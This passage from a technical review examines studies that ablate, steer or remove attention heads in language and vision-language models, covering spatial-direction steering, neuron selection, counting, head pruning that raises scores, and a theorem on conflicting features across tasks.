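A ranking of single heads doesn't show how the top heads work as a group, so Stöhr and colleagues run two further tests. The first removes the top heads by mean ablation. If the model can no longer do the task, those heads are necessary. The second keeps only the top heads, which are sufficient if the model can still do the task.

Both tests use the same measure. Let D(H) be the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers when only the heads in the set H are intact. The score is

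(D(H) − D(none)) / (D(all) − D(none))

For example, suppose the margin in favour of the right answer is 5 points in the intact model, 1 in a model with no working heads, and 1.4 in a partly ablated model. The partly ablated model then scores (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.1.

Removing 1 head in Gemma, 7 in Ministral or 12 in InternVL is typically enough to push the score below 0.1 and keep it there. These are between 0.4% and 1.0% of each language model's heads. When the researchers removed heads in random order, they had to remove 91, 208 and 576 respectively, or between a quarter and a half of the heads.

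However, keeping only the top heads gives a score of about zero, and the score rises above 0.5 only when at least 70% of the heads are intact. This is not very surprising, because a model also needs heads to read the question, identify the dog and produce a suitable word. The sufficiency test also does little to identify which heads matter most, since random sets give similar results to the top-ranked ones. The necessary heads are better seen as a bottleneck for the judgement than as a separate module for spatial reasoning.

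In Gemma, removing the top one or two heads sometimes made the model prefer the wrong answer, apparently because other heads favored that answer and nothing was left to outweigh them. Removing up to four heads left the model with no preference.

Stöhr and colleagues steer the necessary heads, because steering 70% of the model would probably have many side effects. But as the bracket task showed, a necessary head isn't always a good one to amplify, so we can only tell from the steering results whether amplifying these heads helps.

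### Making a head more emphatic

For each head, let μ be its average output, and let v be the direction from its average output on one answer, such as "right", to its average on the opposite answer, "left". After scaling v to length 1, the steering rule is

h ← h + α⟨h − μ, v⟩v

where the dot product ⟨h − μ, v⟩ is the head output's deviation from its average along v. The rule multiplies this deviation by 1 + α and leaves the rest of the output alone. With α = 2.75, the value used in the main experiments, a deviation of 2 becomes 2 + 2.75 × 2 = 7.5, and a deviation of −2 becomes −7.5. The method uses separate averages and directions for image tokens and text tokens, and changes the head at all of them.

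Replacing v with −v makes no difference, because the two minus signs cancel, so the rule can be applied without knowing which answer is right. Like scaling, it amplifies a head's signal even when the head is wrong, so it can only help if the chosen heads are more reliable than the model as a whole. The rule barely changes a head whose output is close to its average and so doesn't clearly favor one answer.

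### Gains on directions

The next table gives F1 scores before and after steering. Each is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. A model that always outputs "above" is right half the time but has an F1 of about 33%. The figures for plain shapes are averages over dots, squares and triangles.

| Task | Gemma | Ministral | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, left or right | 86.7 → 96.5 | 68.1 → 88.5 | 100 → 100 |
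| Shapes, above or below | 62.3 → 81.4 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 99.9 |
| 3D objects, left or right | 87.9 → 93.3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| 3D objects, above or below | 35.4 → 41.2 | 100 → 97.7 | 100 → 99.9 |
| 3D objects, front or behind | 33.8 → 33.7 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Photos, left or right | 68.3 → 73.5 | 84.5 → 84.0 | 100 → 99.8 |
| Photos, above or below | 54.7 → 66.8 | 54.3 → 62.9 | 62.3 → 74.9 |
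| Photos, front or behind | 34.2 → 34.2 | 63.4 → 87.4 | 95.8 → 99.9 |
| Average gain | +7.2 | +6.3 | +2.0 |

The effect of steering varies widely around these averages. In 10 of the 24 cases, the model already scores at or near 100%, which leaves little or no room for improvement, and steering lowers Ministral's score by 2.3 points on 3D objects above or below each other. In the other 14 cases, the average gain is about 9 points. InternVL's average gain of 2.0 points comes entirely from two tasks.

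Steering doesn't improve Gemma's judgements of front and behind. Without steering, Gemma gives the same answer to almost every such question, so the steered head probably carries no useful signal to amplify.

Stöhr and colleagues also steered random sets of heads of the same size, with the same α. On average, F1 changed by +0.1 points in Gemma, −0.5 in Ministral and −0.1 in InternVL. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, and few of the experiments described so far include a test this direct. A stricter control would use more than five random draws and take them from the same layers as the chosen heads. In Gemma, each draw is also just one head.

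One head can account for much of the gain. Steering only Ministral's top head improved its accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 6.5 points for steering all seven. In InternVL, whose heads each have a smaller effect on the answer, steering one head added only 0.1 points.

The researchers fitted μ, v and α on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, keeping both images of a pair on the same side. They don't describe a similar split for choosing the heads, so they probably used some of the test images to do it. This flaw is probably not serious, because the same heads rank highly across the datasets. The ranking also uses only pairs the model already gets right, so it can't favour heads that happen to fix particular mistakes in the test set.

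All of these gains are in-domain, because μ and v come from each dataset's own training half. Applying the directions from the plain shapes to the photos would have tested near transfer. The same α does work for all three models, and for each model the same heads work on shapes, 3D objects and photos. The study also has no prompt baseline, so it is unclear whether asking the model to describe each object's position first would help as much.

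### Fixed pushes and wider attention changes

Stöhr and colleagues compared their rule with three others. The first, ITI's fixed push applied to the same heads, lowered the average F1 by 0.2 to 0.4 points in all three models.

The fixed push was much weaker than in the original truthfulness experiments, with an α of 0.1 instead of 15. Stronger pushes mostly reduced accuracy on the training images, and no single value of α suited every model. Choosing α separately for three promising cases raised accuracy on the test images by 2.0 to 3.1 points, while projective steering raised it by 3.4 to 20.2 points in the same cases.

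The fixed push in this comparison goes from the heads' average output on wrong answers to their average on right ones. It isn't a constant push towards "left", which would spoil as many answers as it fixed. Projective steering uses both a different direction and a different rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much of projective steering's advantage comes from adapting to the input.

The comparison also provides little evidence about how to choose heads. The paper argues for patching over probing, and the COMPASS results on mathematics support this, but none of the paper's experiments uses projective steering on heads with accurate probes. The fixed push failed even on heads chosen by patching.

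The other two methods, ScalingVis and AdaptVis, change how every head in the language model spreads its attention over the image. ScalingVis applies the same change throughout, while AdaptVis sharpens attention when the model is confident and broadens it when the model isn't. The table shows the average change on the directional tasks, in points.

| Method | Gemma, F1 | Gemma, accuracy | Ministral, F1 | InternVL, F1 |
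|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalingVis | +5.9 | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| AdaptVis | +6.7 | +4.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Projective steering | +7.2 | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.0 |

AdaptVis nearly matches projective steering on Gemma in F1 but is far behind in accuracy. Part of its F1 gain comes from the model varying its guesses. On photos of objects in front of or behind each other, both attention methods raised Gemma's F1 by 8.4 points while its accuracy fell by 0.2. The model had nearly always given the same answer, and it now gave both but was still right only half the time.

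### General questions about images

Stöhr and colleagues checked for side effects with yes-or-no questions from three general datasets. GQA and VQAv2 have questions about many aspects of a picture, and POPE has questions about whether a particular object is present. They removed all questions about directions, so these tests can't show whether the model's improvement at judging directions carries over to new questions about direction.

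The next table gives the average change in F1, which here counts "yes" as the answer to detect.

| Model | POPE | GQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| InternVL | −0.4 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Ministral | −0.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

Only Gemma shows no degradation on general questions, although the abstract reports none overall. Ministral loses 0.9 to 1.9 points, but its accuracy on GQA falls by only about 0.3 points on average, so most of its F1 loss there comes from answering "yes" less often rather than from interpreting the images less well.

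InternVL's loss seems more likely to be real. Its accuracy on GQA falls with all twelve sets of steering parameters, by an average of 2.4 points, which is more than the 1.4 points it gains on the directional tasks. The parameters that produce its largest gain, on photos of objects above or below each other, also cause its largest F1 loss on GQA, 4.4 points. Steering InternVL all the time would probably not be worthwhile, since it already answers most directional questions perfectly.

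Gemma's accuracy on GQA rises by about two points with the parameters for shapes above or below each other. The gain probably comes from the model saying "yes" less often, rather than from transfer. In one case, accuracy rises from 60.6% to 62.9% while F1 falls from 67.8% to 67.1%. These scores imply that Gemma's share of "yes" answers fell from about 72% to 63%, when the right share is 50%. The same shift would have lowered the accuracy of a model that says "yes" too rarely.

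ScalingVis and AdaptVis are riskier for Gemma. With the settings chosen for 3D objects above or below each other, they lowered its accuracy on VQAv2 by about 17 points. Projective steering didn't lower Gemma's accuracy on any of these datasets by more than 1.2 points.

### Using heads to find neurons

Experimenters can also use heads to choose other parts of a model to amplify. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) introduce HONES, which uses important heads to find important MLP neurons, then scales only the neurons. They test it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, writing a caption, and picking the right caption from 50 candidates.

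For each task, HONES first replaces each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and ranks the heads by how much this lowers performance. It keeps the top 30 in LLaVA and the top 25 in Qwen. It then measures how much each neuron raises the score of the right answer, and how much of that contribution disappears when one of the top heads is knocked out.

Suppose a neuron adds 0.8 to the score of the right answer, "cat". With head A knocked out it adds 0.3, and with head B knocked out it adds 0.9. The drop is 0.5 for head A and 0 for head B, because the method counts an increase as zero. If head A accounts for 60% of the two heads' importance and head B for 40%, the neuron's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3. A neuron scores highly only if it supports the right answer and depends on the important heads.

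Using the heads makes the search for neurons more accurate. Switching off the top 1% of neurons found by HONES reduces performance by 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, averaged over the four tasks. The drops are 5.3% and 8.2% when the method searches without the heads, and 6.9% and 11.6% when it searches with randomly chosen heads.

To improve the models, Wang and colleagues train a multiplier for each neuron in a subset of the top neurons, mostly ones that matter for more than one task. They train on 2,000 images, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. On new images from the same collection, the average score over the four tasks rises by 2.2 points in LLaVA and 1.4 in Qwen. Training multipliers for random neurons has no effect.

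The researchers then ran tests on three other datasets: GQA for questions, TextVQA for reading text, and Flickr30k for both caption tasks. They tested the original multipliers unchanged and also trained new ones on 20% of each new dataset. All scores are out of 100, but each task has its own measure.

| Test | LLaVA | Unchanged | Refitted | Qwen | Unchanged | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
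| GQA | 61.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| TextVQA | 47.0 | 47.4 | 48.8 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Flickr30k, writing captions | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Flickr30k, picking captions | 86.3 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Average | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 57.9 |

The "unchanged" columns test near transfer. All eight scores rise, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Refitting the multipliers gives gains about three times as large, but it reuses only the location of the neurons. As before, fitting multipliers to random neurons gives no gain, which supports the claim about location.

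Wang and colleagues use separate multipliers for each task and don't report applying one task's multipliers to another, such as using those for question answering to write captions, so the results don't address far transfer. Using heads clearly improves the search for neurons that a task needs. But the study never steers neurons found without heads, so it doesn't test whether using heads also leads to better steering.

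### Teaching a model to count

The best evidence in this area for gains on a different ability comes from counting, although most of it isn't about steering. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B is shown one to ten black dots, it counts them correctly only 76% of the time. They looked for the heads involved by patching between images with the same layout but different numbers of dots.

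Of the model's 784 heads, 43 had a noticeable effect on the answer. Up to about layer 15, information about the number of dots is mainly in the image tokens. Over the next seven or so layers, it moves to the last token of the prompt, partly through heads that attend strongly to the image. Some late heads barely attend to the image. One in layer 26 gives it only 3% of its attention, yet the token this head promotes most is the correct number 55% of the time. It presumably uses a count that earlier heads wrote into the residual stream.

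The researchers' intervention has three parts:

- **Fine-tuning.** They use LoRA to train the attention weights in every layer on 8,000 simple images of dots and polygons, with one to ten objects in each.
- **An attention penalty.** During training, it encourages the heads in a few layers to attend to the objects rather than the background.
- **Changes to the counting heads.** After training, they sharpen the attention of these heads by multiplying its scores before the softmax, and rescale the heads' outputs according to their importance.

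For example, multiplying the scores by 1.2 would change the toy head's attention weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. The actual multiplier also depends on the head's importance.

Only the third part is steering. The next table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy as Che and colleagues add the parts one by one. The first two tests involve counting objects in unfamiliar pictures, some generated and some real. The other three cover university subjects (MMMU), everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista).

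| Version | Generated photos | Real photos | MMMU | RealWorldQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 73.5% | 58.8% | 54.9% | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.8% | 61.7% | 56.0% | 63.1% | 58.1% |
| With attention penalty | 82.3% | 63.3% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 58.2% |
| With changes to heads | 84.8% | 64.2% | 56.3% | 64.1% | 58.3% |

Training on dots and polygons clearly carries over to counting real objects. The average gain on the two counting tests is 8.4 points, and the changes to heads contribute 1.7 of those points. That contribution is uncertain because the set of generated photos has only about 180 images, so the 2.5-point gain from the last step amounts to four or five images.

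The improvement also seems to extend to larger counts than those used in training. After training on one to ten objects, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 35.0% to 48.2% on images with 11 to 20 dots, and from 10.4% to 18.3% on images with 21 to 30. Gains transferred less consistently for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weakest of the three models tested. It gained 5.8 points on the generated photos but only 0.8 on the main set of real ones.

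On the three general tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains 1.5 points on average, Qwen3-VL-8B gains 1.9 and LLaVA gains 0.9. If these gains reflect better reasoning about images, they are far transfer from counting. But general tests of this kind include some questions that require counting, and the paper doesn't report results without them.

Steering the heads adds only 0.14 points to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 1.5-point gain, or about one extra question on each test. Fine-tuning alone accounts for about 1.0 points, and the attention penalty for another 0.4. Che and colleagues don't report steering a model without the fine-tuning, or steering random heads.

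To check whether any simple visual training would have the same effect, the researchers trained the model to name the colour or shape of a single object. It learned this almost perfectly, but its average on the general tests fell by 0.3 points. This makes it less likely that the gains from counting come only from practice with short answers about images. However, the colour and shape training used fewer images and different LoRA settings than the counting training, and the model had less to learn, since it could already name 78% of the shapes.

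The researchers' explanation is that counting relies on heads that other kinds of visual reasoning also need, while naming a colour doesn't need them. The fine-tuning changes every layer, so the gains could equally come from outside those heads. A more direct test would compare training only the 43 counting heads with training only 43 random ones.

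## Improving a task by removing heads

Removing a few heads destroyed a model's ability to tell left from right in the experiments on images, but removing a head can also raise a score. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) removed heads one at a time from the 96 in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of the removals changed translation quality significantly, and 4 of those improved it. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) disabled heads in BERT, an early Google model, by making them attend equally to every token. On every task tested, disabling the right head raised the score, by between 0.1% and 1.2%. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) later matched or improved the scores of newer models by removing whole layers, chosen separately for each task.

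In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for harmful heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters. They also proved that, in a very simple attention model, ordinary training can produce a head whose removal improves one task and damages another.

### A search in two stages

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter remove a head by setting its output to zero at every token, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For each model and task, they use a discovery set that contains none of the test questions to choose which heads to remove.

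In the first stage, they remove each head alone and rank the heads by how much accuracy rises. If two heads tie, the one whose removal makes fewer correct answers wrong ranks higher. In the second stage, they keep the top ten heads and try removing every pair and every group of three, which gives 45 pairs and 120 triples. They pick the best option among these combinations and the ten single heads, and fix that choice before running the test questions.

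SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B each have 576 heads, so one search takes 741 runs through the discovery set. Trying every triple would take almost 32 million runs. The researchers acknowledge that the shortcut can miss good combinations. For example, if two heads have the same harmful effect, removing either one alone may change nothing. Neither would then reach the top ten, even though removing both would help.

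### The gains in numbers of questions

The four tasks are Arithmetic (short calculations), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible way to continue a text) and MBPP (programming problems). SmolLM3 ran with its long reasoning mode turned off. The last column of the table shows each gain as a number of extra correct answers.

| Model and task | Intact | Heads removed | Extra correct answers |
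|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, Arithmetic | 70.4% | 83.5% | 131 of 1,000 |
| SmolLM3, BoolQ | 82.6% | 84.9% | 77 of 3,270 |
| SmolLM3, HellaSwag | 75.8% | 77.1% | 130 of 10,042 |
| SmolLM3, MBPP | 50.4% | 52.0% | 8 of 500 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arithmetic | 89.5% | 90.9% | 14 of 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BoolQ | 80.2% | 82.4% | 70 of 3,270 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HellaSwag | 75.0% | 76.7% | 164 of 10,042 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MBPP | 60.4% | 62.2% | 9 of 500 |
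| Llama-3.2-3B, Arithmetic | 68.0% | 74.3% | 63 of 1,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BoolQ | 78.7% | 81.3% | 83 of 3,270 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | 71.6% | 73.8% | 215 of 10,042 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MBPP | 47.8% | 53.0% | 26 of 500 |

All twelve scores rise, but the paper gives no error bars. As with Llama 2's gain on HumanEval, the smallest gains are hard to judge without knowing how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. On MBPP, SmolLM3's gain of 8 and Qwen's gain of 9 could be chance if about 20 or more answers changed. Qwen's gain of 14 on Arithmetic could be chance if more than about 50 changed.

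The other nine gains are almost certainly more than noise. On BoolQ, for instance, Qwen got 70 more of the 3,270 questions right, a gain of about two points. That would be consistent with chance only if removing the heads had changed nearly 1,300 answers. On a small test, a two-point gain could be noise.

The biggest gain was SmolLM3's on Arithmetic, where removing heads eliminated 44% of the model's errors. The paper doesn't list the removed heads, so it is unclear what they were doing. They may have interfered with the calculation or led the model to answer in a form that the scoring didn't accept. On BoolQ, removing heads could raise the score just by making the model output "yes" more or less often. The paper also has no prompt baseline, so we can't tell how much of these gains a better prompt would bring.

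All twelve results are in-domain, since the researchers chose heads separately for each model and task and tested them on other questions from the same dataset. They don't report what happens to HellaSwag or MBPP when they remove the heads chosen for Arithmetic, so the results don't show whether removing heads for one task helps or harms the others. Testing each of the twelve choices on the other three tasks would have taken only 36 more runs, and it would have been a natural check because *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had already identified heads whose removal mainly harms performance on one task.

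Some older evidence suggests that the effect of removing a head carries over to new data for the same task. Michel and colleagues repeated their removals on a second test set with a different kind of text, and the effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5.

### Whether other heads would do as well

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter didn't compare their chosen heads with random ones. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling a random head in BERT raised the average score on two of the tasks they tried, so a gain on such a task is weak evidence about the particular head.

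In newer models, the choice of heads can matter a great deal when an experimenter removes many at once. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed 40 or more heads from two small models and measured their accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy was 28 to 32 points lower when Mishra ranked the heads nearly arbitrarily than when he ranked them by how much each helped the model predict worked solutions. But Mishra was looking for heads that a model can do without, so the result doesn't show whether removing up to three chosen heads would raise a score more than removing random ones.

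The choice of heads may also depend on the discovery questions. In Mishra's experiments, the sample used to rank the heads caused more variation in the results than the test problems did. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter say they haven't properly measured how stable their choices are across samples.

Their separate test questions do avoid a flaw in an earlier study of mathematics, which had none. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed single heads from four layers of four models and tested each version on MATH-500. In three of the models, removing head 3 in the first layer cut accuracy to nearly zero. Removing one head in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced the largest gain, 16 points on counting and probability.

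However, the researchers picked that head using the same problems they scored it on. The scores are consistent with a category of 38 problems, which would make the gain six problems. The head was also the best of 48 they tried, 12 in each of four layers. Suppose each removal changed 8 of the 38 answers, and each change was equally likely to fix or spoil an answer. Even if no head was harmful, chance alone would then produce a net gain of six or more problems for at least one of the 48 heads about four times in five.

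The second part of the study is less prone to this problem. The researchers used 1,500 training problems to learn which head to remove for each new question, and tested the method on separate problems. It beat ordinary sampling and removing random heads for nearly every number of attempts. But a question counted as solved if any of the model's attempts was right, so the gain is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer.

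### Two tasks and one disputed feature

It seems odd that training would leave a model with heads that make it worse at something. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter offer a possible reason, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It has three heads and three input features, U, V and W, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. It learns two tasks at once:

- **Task A.** The input contains U and V, and the right answer is bV.
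- **Task B.** The input contains U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW.

The numbers a, b and c are positive and fixed. The tasks differ in how they should use U, which is irrelevant to task A but needs a weight of a in task B. For example, U might record whether a message is in capital letters, which doesn't matter for judging the grammar (task A) but does for judging how angry the writer is (task B).

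Although the model uses softmax attention, its prediction reduces to a weighted sum, with the same three weights for both tasks:

prediction = w₀U + w₁V + w₂W

The average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

V and W cause no conflict, so training can set w₁ to b and w₂ to c exactly. The weight on U, w₀, has to be a compromise. The sum w₀² + (w₀ − a)² is smallest when w₀ is a/2, which the paper calls t. Each task then has an error of t².

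For instance, if a is 6, the best weight is 3 and each task has an error of 9. Setting the weight to 0 would reduce task A's error to 0 but raise task B's to 36.

### How the feature ends up in one head

The weight on U is the sum of three contributions, one from each head. A total of 3 could be 1 + 1 + 1 or 3 + 0 + 0, and the predictions would be the same. But deleting one head removes a third of the weight in the first case and either all or none of it in the second, depending on the head.

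The paper proves that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, leads to the second kind of solution if the model starts from small enough random values and takes small enough steps. A head's contribution to a feature's weight is

o · v · tanh(qk)

where q, k, v and o are four numbers that training adjusts. They belong to the head's query, key, value and output projection. For small values, tanh(qk) is almost equal to qk, so the contribution is roughly the product of all four numbers.

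Each training step changes each number in proportion to the product of the other three. If all four are 0.1, that product is 0.001. If all four are 0.2, it is 0.008. A head whose numbers start out twice as large therefore grows eight times as fast at first, and its lead widens. (If the product of the four numbers starts out negative, one of them has to change sign first, which delays that head.)

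Once the leading head has brought the total weight close to its target, little error remains to drive further changes, so the other two heads stay near their starting values and contribute very little.

Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the other features. Suppose that U ends up in head 1. V and W then each have a 2/3 probability of ending up in a different head, so the probability that both do is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In these cases, deleting head 1 removes U from the model and practically nothing else.

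### What the removal costs

Removing U drops its weight from t to 0. Task A needs a weight of 0, so its error falls to 0. Task B needs a weight of 2t, so its error rises to (2t)² = 4t². The table also gives the numbers for a = 6.

| | Task A's error | Task B's error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | t² (9) | t² (9) | t² (9) |
| Head removed | 0 (0) | 4t² (36) | 2t² (18) |

Task A's error falls by t² and task B's rises by 3t², even though the model had reached the best possible joint result, with unlimited data and no noise. An improvement from removing a head therefore doesn't show that training went wrong.

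The head carries only U with probability 4/9. If W shares a head with U but V doesn't, removing the head still reduces task A's error to 0, though task B also loses W. Counting these cases, task A improves with probability at least 2/3.

Removing a head can be bad on average but still useful to someone who knows which task the model is doing. Removing the head for task A and keeping it for task B gives an error of 0 on A and t² on B, which is better than any single setting of the weights can achieve.

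The paper considers only removal, but the same formulas also apply to amplifying the head. Doubling the head's output raises the weight on U from t to 2t, which reduces task B's error to 0 and raises task A's to 4t². In this model, doubling the head's output therefore harms task A as much as removing the head harms task B.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter's theorem is about a model that receives its features ready-made and has simplified matrices that don't let features interact. They say the theorem gives one possible cause of helpful removals but doesn't identify the cause of the gains in SmolLM3, Qwen or Llama. They also don't expect removing heads to help every model on every task.

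The biggest difference from a real model may be that the weight on U can't depend on the task. A language model's prompt usually makes the task clear, and the model's later layers can use that information to ignore irrelevant features. Real models might therefore avoid many of these conflicts.

The missing tests on other tasks would also help explain a gain on Arithmetic. If the gain came from a conflict, removing the head should hurt performance on another task, whereas removing an unreliable head, like the bracket heads that push towards wrong answers, might not.

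### Conflicts between languages and between sources

Two earlier studies show such conflicts in trained models. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on English examples from XNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then looked for harmful heads in each of 15 languages.

Held and Yang measured each head by its Shapley value, which is the average change in accuracy from switching the head on, over many random combinations of the other heads. A negative value means the head lowers accuracy on average. They estimated the values from 512 examples per language and removed the four to nine heads whose values were clearly negative.

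Removing the selected heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.6 points on average and by 3.8 in Chinese. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by several points in most languages, so the choice of heads mattered. In a second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, removing random heads also improved accuracy in Chinese. Removing 18 selected heads raised it from 50.2% to 62.6%, while removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, about two fifths of the gain.

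Held and Yang also removed the four heads chosen on English XNLI and tested the model on the other 14 languages. Zero ablation has no direction or strength to fit, so they could apply exactly the same intervention to each language. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 14, and the average gain of 1.6 points was as large as when they chose heads for each language separately. This is good evidence of near transfer, but the 13 gains are not independent because the test sentences are translations of one another.

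Swahili was the exception. One head in layer 6 helps the model with Swahili and harms it in the other 14 languages, much like the disputed feature in the theorem. Still, Swahili accuracy fell by only 0.1 points when Held and Yang removed the heads chosen on English, so a real conflict can be far more lopsided than the one in the theorem.

The second study involves a sharper conflict. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked for the capital of France. Some heads in late layers promote the answer the model learned in training ("Paris"), and others promote the one in the prompt ("Rome"). The researchers found both kinds with a form of activation patching and removed one kind at a time. The table shows which answer LLaMA2-7B gave on questions about capitals.

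| LLaMA2-7B | Answer from memory | Answer from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| Prompt heads removed | 98.1% | 1.2% |
| Memory heads removed | 1.6% | 97.4% |

Removing heads is an improvement only if the user wants the kind of answer it produces. Removing the memory heads helps when a document is more up to date than the model's knowledge, but hurts when the document is wrong.

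When LLaMA2-7B was told to rely on the text in the prompt, 96.6% of its answers came from the prompt, nearly as many as when the memory heads were removed. But telling it to rely on its own knowledge lowered its use of memory to 36.0%, so only removing heads worked in that direction.

Jin and colleagues found the heads using only questions about capitals, then tested the effect of removing them on other kinds of fact. The share of questions LLaMA2-7B answered from memory rose from 18.8% to 73.7% for official languages and from 30.9% to 90.5% for continents. This is near transfer, since the facts are new but the conflict between memory and context is the same. They tuned the number of removed heads on development data, which may have involved some refitting.

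Jin and colleagues also tested models on ordinary questions with passages from a search, at least one of which was relevant. Removing heads that hinder the use of the passages raised the models' recall of correct answers by 6.2% on average. They warn that the removed heads may have other functions, and they didn't test how removing them affects the models' other abilities.

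## Whether different tasks and domains use the same heads

Scaling a head or redirecting its attention can help with a new task only if the head does something useful in that task. Adding a fixed vector depends less on what the head normally does, but later layers have to use that vector in much the same way on the original and new tasks.

Even when two tasks use the same heads, gains on one may not carry over to the other. Suppose raising the toy head's second number helps with addition and lowering it helps with seating puzzles. Changing that number to improve one task will then harm the other.

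Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on whether tasks share heads. PASTA's profiling found heads that help with several tasks, and some models use many of the same heads to tell left from right and above from below. But the heads LoFiT selected for one task often worked poorly on another. Several studies compare heads across tasks more directly.

### Beliefs, photographs and program code

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe. In a classic test of it, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue because she still believes it is there.

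Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compare this with two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photo shows it. In the other, a short Python program copies a list and then changes an item in the original, and the question is what the same item is in the copy. Each task also has a version in which the correct answer is the new location or value. For example, Alice watches Bob move the truck, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

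The researchers used activation patching at the last token of the prompt to find which of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's 1,920 heads are involved in the task. In one set of prompt pairs, Alice's belief is out of date in the first story and current in the second, but the locations are swapped so that both stories have the same answer. Patching in a head that carries only the answer would change nothing. If patching makes the model switch to the other location, the head must carry information about whether the belief is out of date. The paper calls these divergence heads. To identify answer heads, the researchers used a second set of pairs that changes the answer but not whether the belief is out of date. Most divergence heads are in layers 29 to 35, and most answer heads are in layers 36 to 46.

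The table shows how closely the heads' patching scores on one task correlate with their scores on another.

| Tasks compared | Divergence scores | Answer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Within the belief task, divergence scores and answer scores correlate at only 0.21. Which heads matter therefore depends more on the step the model is carrying out than on the subject. Most of the 1,920 heads score near zero, so the correlations mainly reflect a few dozen heads with large effects.

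The stories always mention the old location first, so divergence heads might only respond to word order. To check this, the researchers wrote pairs of programs with the right answer at the same position in both. Patching the heads they had chosen using belief stories still shifted the model's answers 89% to 99% as much as when the positions differed.

### Directions carry over less well than heads

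Sahin, Webb and Frankland then steered 22 divergence heads, which they had selected using the belief stories, in all three tasks. Each steering direction is the difference between a head's average outputs on out-of-date and current prompts. Steering makes the model treat an out-of-date belief as current, or a current one as out of date, so it favours the wrong answer. The next table shows the shift in the logit difference as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own direction.

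| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

These figures are net of the effect of random directions of the same length. The effect also depends on pairing each head with its own direction. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the 22 heads, the effect was at most one logit, compared with 16 to 23 logits for the unshuffled directions on belief stories.

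The overlap in heads predicts poorly how well a direction transfers. Belief and photograph stories have the lowest correlation between divergence scores, but their directions transfer best. Belief and code have the highest correlation, yet when applied to code, the belief direction has only about a third of the effect of code's own direction. The true figures for transfer may be somewhat higher, because the researchers fitted and tested each task's own direction on the same prompts.

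The experiment doesn't show that steering these heads improves a model. Reversing the push shifted the model toward the right answer, but the paper doesn't report whether accuracy rose. To choose the sign of the push, the experimenter also has to know whether each prompt is out of date.

In a related experiment on a whole layer, the researchers strengthened the signal for the right answer, using four times the usual difference between the two kinds of story. Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 94.2% when Alice's belief was true but fell from 96.9% to 83.1% when it was false. The model had little room to improve, and the change was probably too large.

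The three tasks also share a structure, though their content differs a lot. Each has an old value, an update and a question about which value applies. Tasks with other steps may not use the same heads.

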